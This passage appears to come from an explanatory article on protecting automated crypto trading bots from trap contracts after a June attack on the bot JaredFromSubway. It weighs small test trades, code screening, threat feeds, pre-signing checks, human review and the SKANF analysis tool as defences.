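A patient attacker's contract and an honest one produce the same trading record. Suppose a bot encounters 1,000 unfamiliar wrappers, of which 100 are traps. Half the traps cheat immediately, and the other half wait for a large approval. After a few small trades, the bot has eliminated the 50 traps that cheat immediately, but 50 of the remaining 950 wrappers (5.3%) are still traps. Another thousand successful small trades would leave that figure at 5.3%, because the remaining traps behave like honest wrappers until the bot approves a large amount.

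An operator should use small test trades to filter out crude traps, but shouldn't raise a contract's limit just because it has behaved well. Keeping unfamiliar contracts on a low limit permanently works better, as long as the limit applies to the total approved across all of them.

### Screening contracts by their code

A contract's code can contain warning signs before the contract has done anything wrong. Blockaid reports that the 66 fake wrappers shared identical code and came from one factory. A bot could have treated them as a single counterparty with one shared limit. A limit of 10 WETH would have capped the bot's total loss to the group at that amount, however many wrappers there were.

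This works only while attackers are careless. They can add a few meaningless instructions to each copy to change its fingerprint, or deploy the copies from different accounts. The June attackers probably left the code identical because they had no reason to vary it when targeting JaredFromSubway.

What the code does is harder to disguise. An honest wrapper collects a deposit when the depositor asks it to, so it has little need for a function like the fakes' withdrawal function, which took approved tokens when the attackers told it to. A screening program could search for such a function in any contract that requests an approval, and could have found the fakes' version in June, before the bot left any approvals open.

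Attackers also learn what the screeners look for. DL News describes a token called REPUBLICAN that looked harmless but contained hidden code for taking the tokens back from buyers' wallets. Michael Lewellen of the security company OpenZeppelin told the publication that scam tokens were getting better at avoiding detection.

Thorough analysis also takes longer than a trade allows. SKANF, which Yang and colleagues built to find flaws in bots' contracts, finished analysing about 90% of them within 100 seconds, or roughly eight Ethereum blocks. A screener for tokens and wrappers might be faster or slower, but it would need to examine each contract only once, in advance, and store the result. At 100 seconds each, one machine could screen 36 contracts an hour. Naviglio and colleagues counted about 15 new tokens an hour paired with ether on Uniswap v2, so keeping up with that exchange seems practical,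 though the bot would miss the first minute or two of trading in each token.

### Threat feeds and checks before signing

An operator can also buy this screening as a threat feed, a list of addresses that a security company considers malicious. The bot's software checks each proposed transaction against the feed before signing it. Unlike an allowlist, a feed lets the bot trade with unknown contracts until somebody flags them, so the protection depends on how quickly that happens.

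The time available for a check depends on the network and can be very short. Since July 2025, Base has divided each block into 200-millisecond slices. Looking up an address in a list on the operator's own machine takes far less than a millisecond. A query to another company's server can take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, which might be too slow on Base. The operator can avoid that delay by keeping a local copy of the feed, but the copy will always be slightly out of date.

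A bot's contract can also store the list and enforce it on-chain, so a fault in the off-chain program can't bypass it. Each lookup adds about 2,100 gas, or about 4 cents at a gas price of 10 gwei.

The best evidence that a feed could have helped in June comes from Martin, who writes for a company that sells one. The company's scanner gave three of the fake tokens a risk score of 70 out of 100. Martin says it scored an fWETH token about 25 hours before the sweep, and an fUSDC and an fUSDT token about 18 hours before. If so, all three scores came well before the bot began to leave approvals open.

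Martin's three addresses are a small sample of the 131 fake tokens, and his fWETH address isn't one of the two that CertiK lists. He doesn't show that the bot approved any of the three. He also gives no false-alarm rate. This matters because if 88% of new tokens are honeypots, as Naviglio and colleagues estimated, a scanner that flagged every new token would be right most of the time but useless for trading. The scanner is also open to anyone, so attackers can test a token on it and redeploy until the score is low enough.

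### Blockaid's claim about the first open approval

Blockaid makes a stronger claim for Cosigner, a product it sells for checking transactions before signing. It says the attackers' contracts were flagged across its network, so Cosigner would have stopped the bot "before the first standing approval was ever armed". Its report doesn't give the times that would support this.

The report says in one place that Blockaid flagged the contracts before the final drain, and in another that it did so as the attack was unfolding. Both could be true if the flag came one minute before the drain, when most or all of the approvals were already open. The table shows how much the timing matters, using CertiK's date for the start of the build-up.

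| When the bot receives the flag | What a check before signing would have blocked |
|---|---|
| More than 21 hours before the sweep | Every approval to the fake wrappers |
| 1 hour before | Every approval that the wrappers later used in the theft |
| 6 minutes before | The last bait trade's six WETH approvals, and any others in those minutes |
| 30 seconds before | Nothing |

Blockaid says its monitoring gave six minutes' warning before the theft from Aztec that same week. In June, a six-minute warning could have come after the bot had opened 10 of the 16 WETH allowances. It could still have saved the money if the operator's software had also checked the feed against the bot's existing approvals and cancelled those to flagged contracts. Thirty blocks is enough time to do that automatically. Blockaid's report presents Cosigner as a way to block new approvals, but when a warning comes late,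 cancelling old ones may be more valuable.

Blockaid may have flagged the contracts early from their names, code and common factory. But the report stresses that Blockaid's monitoring judges contracts by what they do, and for the first 20 hours the wrappers collected their payments as legitimate wrappers would. The suspicious behaviour began with the first unused approval, so such monitoring could hardly have prevented that approval.

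Blockaid's claim is much more convincing for a different Cosigner setting, which blocks approvals to any contract that isn't on the operator's allowlist. This setting would have stopped every approval in June, regardless of the flags. But the operator could have got the same protection from a simple spender list, and would have lost as many trades.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Cosigner or Martin's scanner on the June contracts. A fair test would replay the 21 hours in order, using only the flags that existed at each moment, and include legitimate new wrappers to measure false alarms.

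### Human review above a threshold

Some decisions are rare enough for a person to make, but trade size is a poor threshold for selecting them when the agent is a sandwich bot. JaredFromSubway often committed large sums for tiny profits, so a size limit would have sent routine trades to a reviewer and let the first bait trade, at about $13, pass without review.

A better trigger for human review is the first approval for an unfamiliar spender. The bot skips the trade and may use the contract later if a person reviews and approves it. The review takes minutes or hours, so the bot misses the first opportunities, but an honest wrapper will usually offer more later. In June, a reviewer would have seen a contract less than a day old that had a famous token's name and a function for taking other people's money.

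Reviewing every new token this way would be impractical. One exchange gets 15 new tokens an hour, so at ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 60 hours of work a day. Unfamiliar spenders are probably much less common, because most trades don't require an approval.

Reviewers can also be deceived. In 2026, thieves took $285 million from the trading platform Drift. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) compares the theft to North Korean schemes in which operatives use false identities to build relationships and gain access. It warns that when a few people can authorise important transactions, they become targets. A reviewer who can only add a contract to the list, within fixed spending limits, is a less valuable target than one who can move the reserves.

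### Testing the bot's own contract

Operators can also look for the faults that a malicious contract would exploit. Yang and colleagues estimate that searchers could have avoided $2.45 million of the $2.76 million in recorded losses, or 89%, if they had used the tool SKANF before the thefts. SKANF flagged 27 of the 36 robbed contracts, and the $2.45 million is the total those 27 lost.

This is good evidence that the faults were detectable, but operators would probably have saved less than 89% in practice. The figure assumes that each operator would have run the tool in time, believed the result and repaired the contract correctly, and that the attackers wouldn't have found another way in.

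SKANF uses a contract's past transactions to guide its search, and an operator may not have any before deployment. Without them, SKANF flagged 738 of the 6,554 bot contracts instead of 1,046, about 30% fewer. An operator could partly make up for this by running test trades on a private copy of the chain. If the past transactions for the 36 victims included the thefts themselves, the faults would have been easier to find after the thefts than before.

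An operator would need other checks for cases like the nine victims that SKANF missed. In four of them, the software that translates the compiled code failed. In the other five, SKANF wrongly classified the vulnerable part of the contract as unreachable. SKANF also can't currently detect a flaw found in a contract that takes the recipient of a payment from the value another contract returns. An attacker who controls the other contract can name themselves as the recipient.

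The 89% also doesn't apply to thefts like the one in June, because SKANF doesn't look for leftover approvals.

Finding a flaw helps only if the operator learns of it before the money is gone. Blockchain transfers are final, so flagging a contract after a theft can protect only other people who might deal with it. Attackers who build a trap for one bot can also use new contracts for the next. Even if someone finds a flaw early, they may not be able to tell the operator. Zellic's researchers read the compiled code of one of Ethereum's largest bots, which made about $1,000 a day before costs, and found that anyone could take all the tokens in its contract. They tried to warn the operator but couldn't, because the operator was anonymous.
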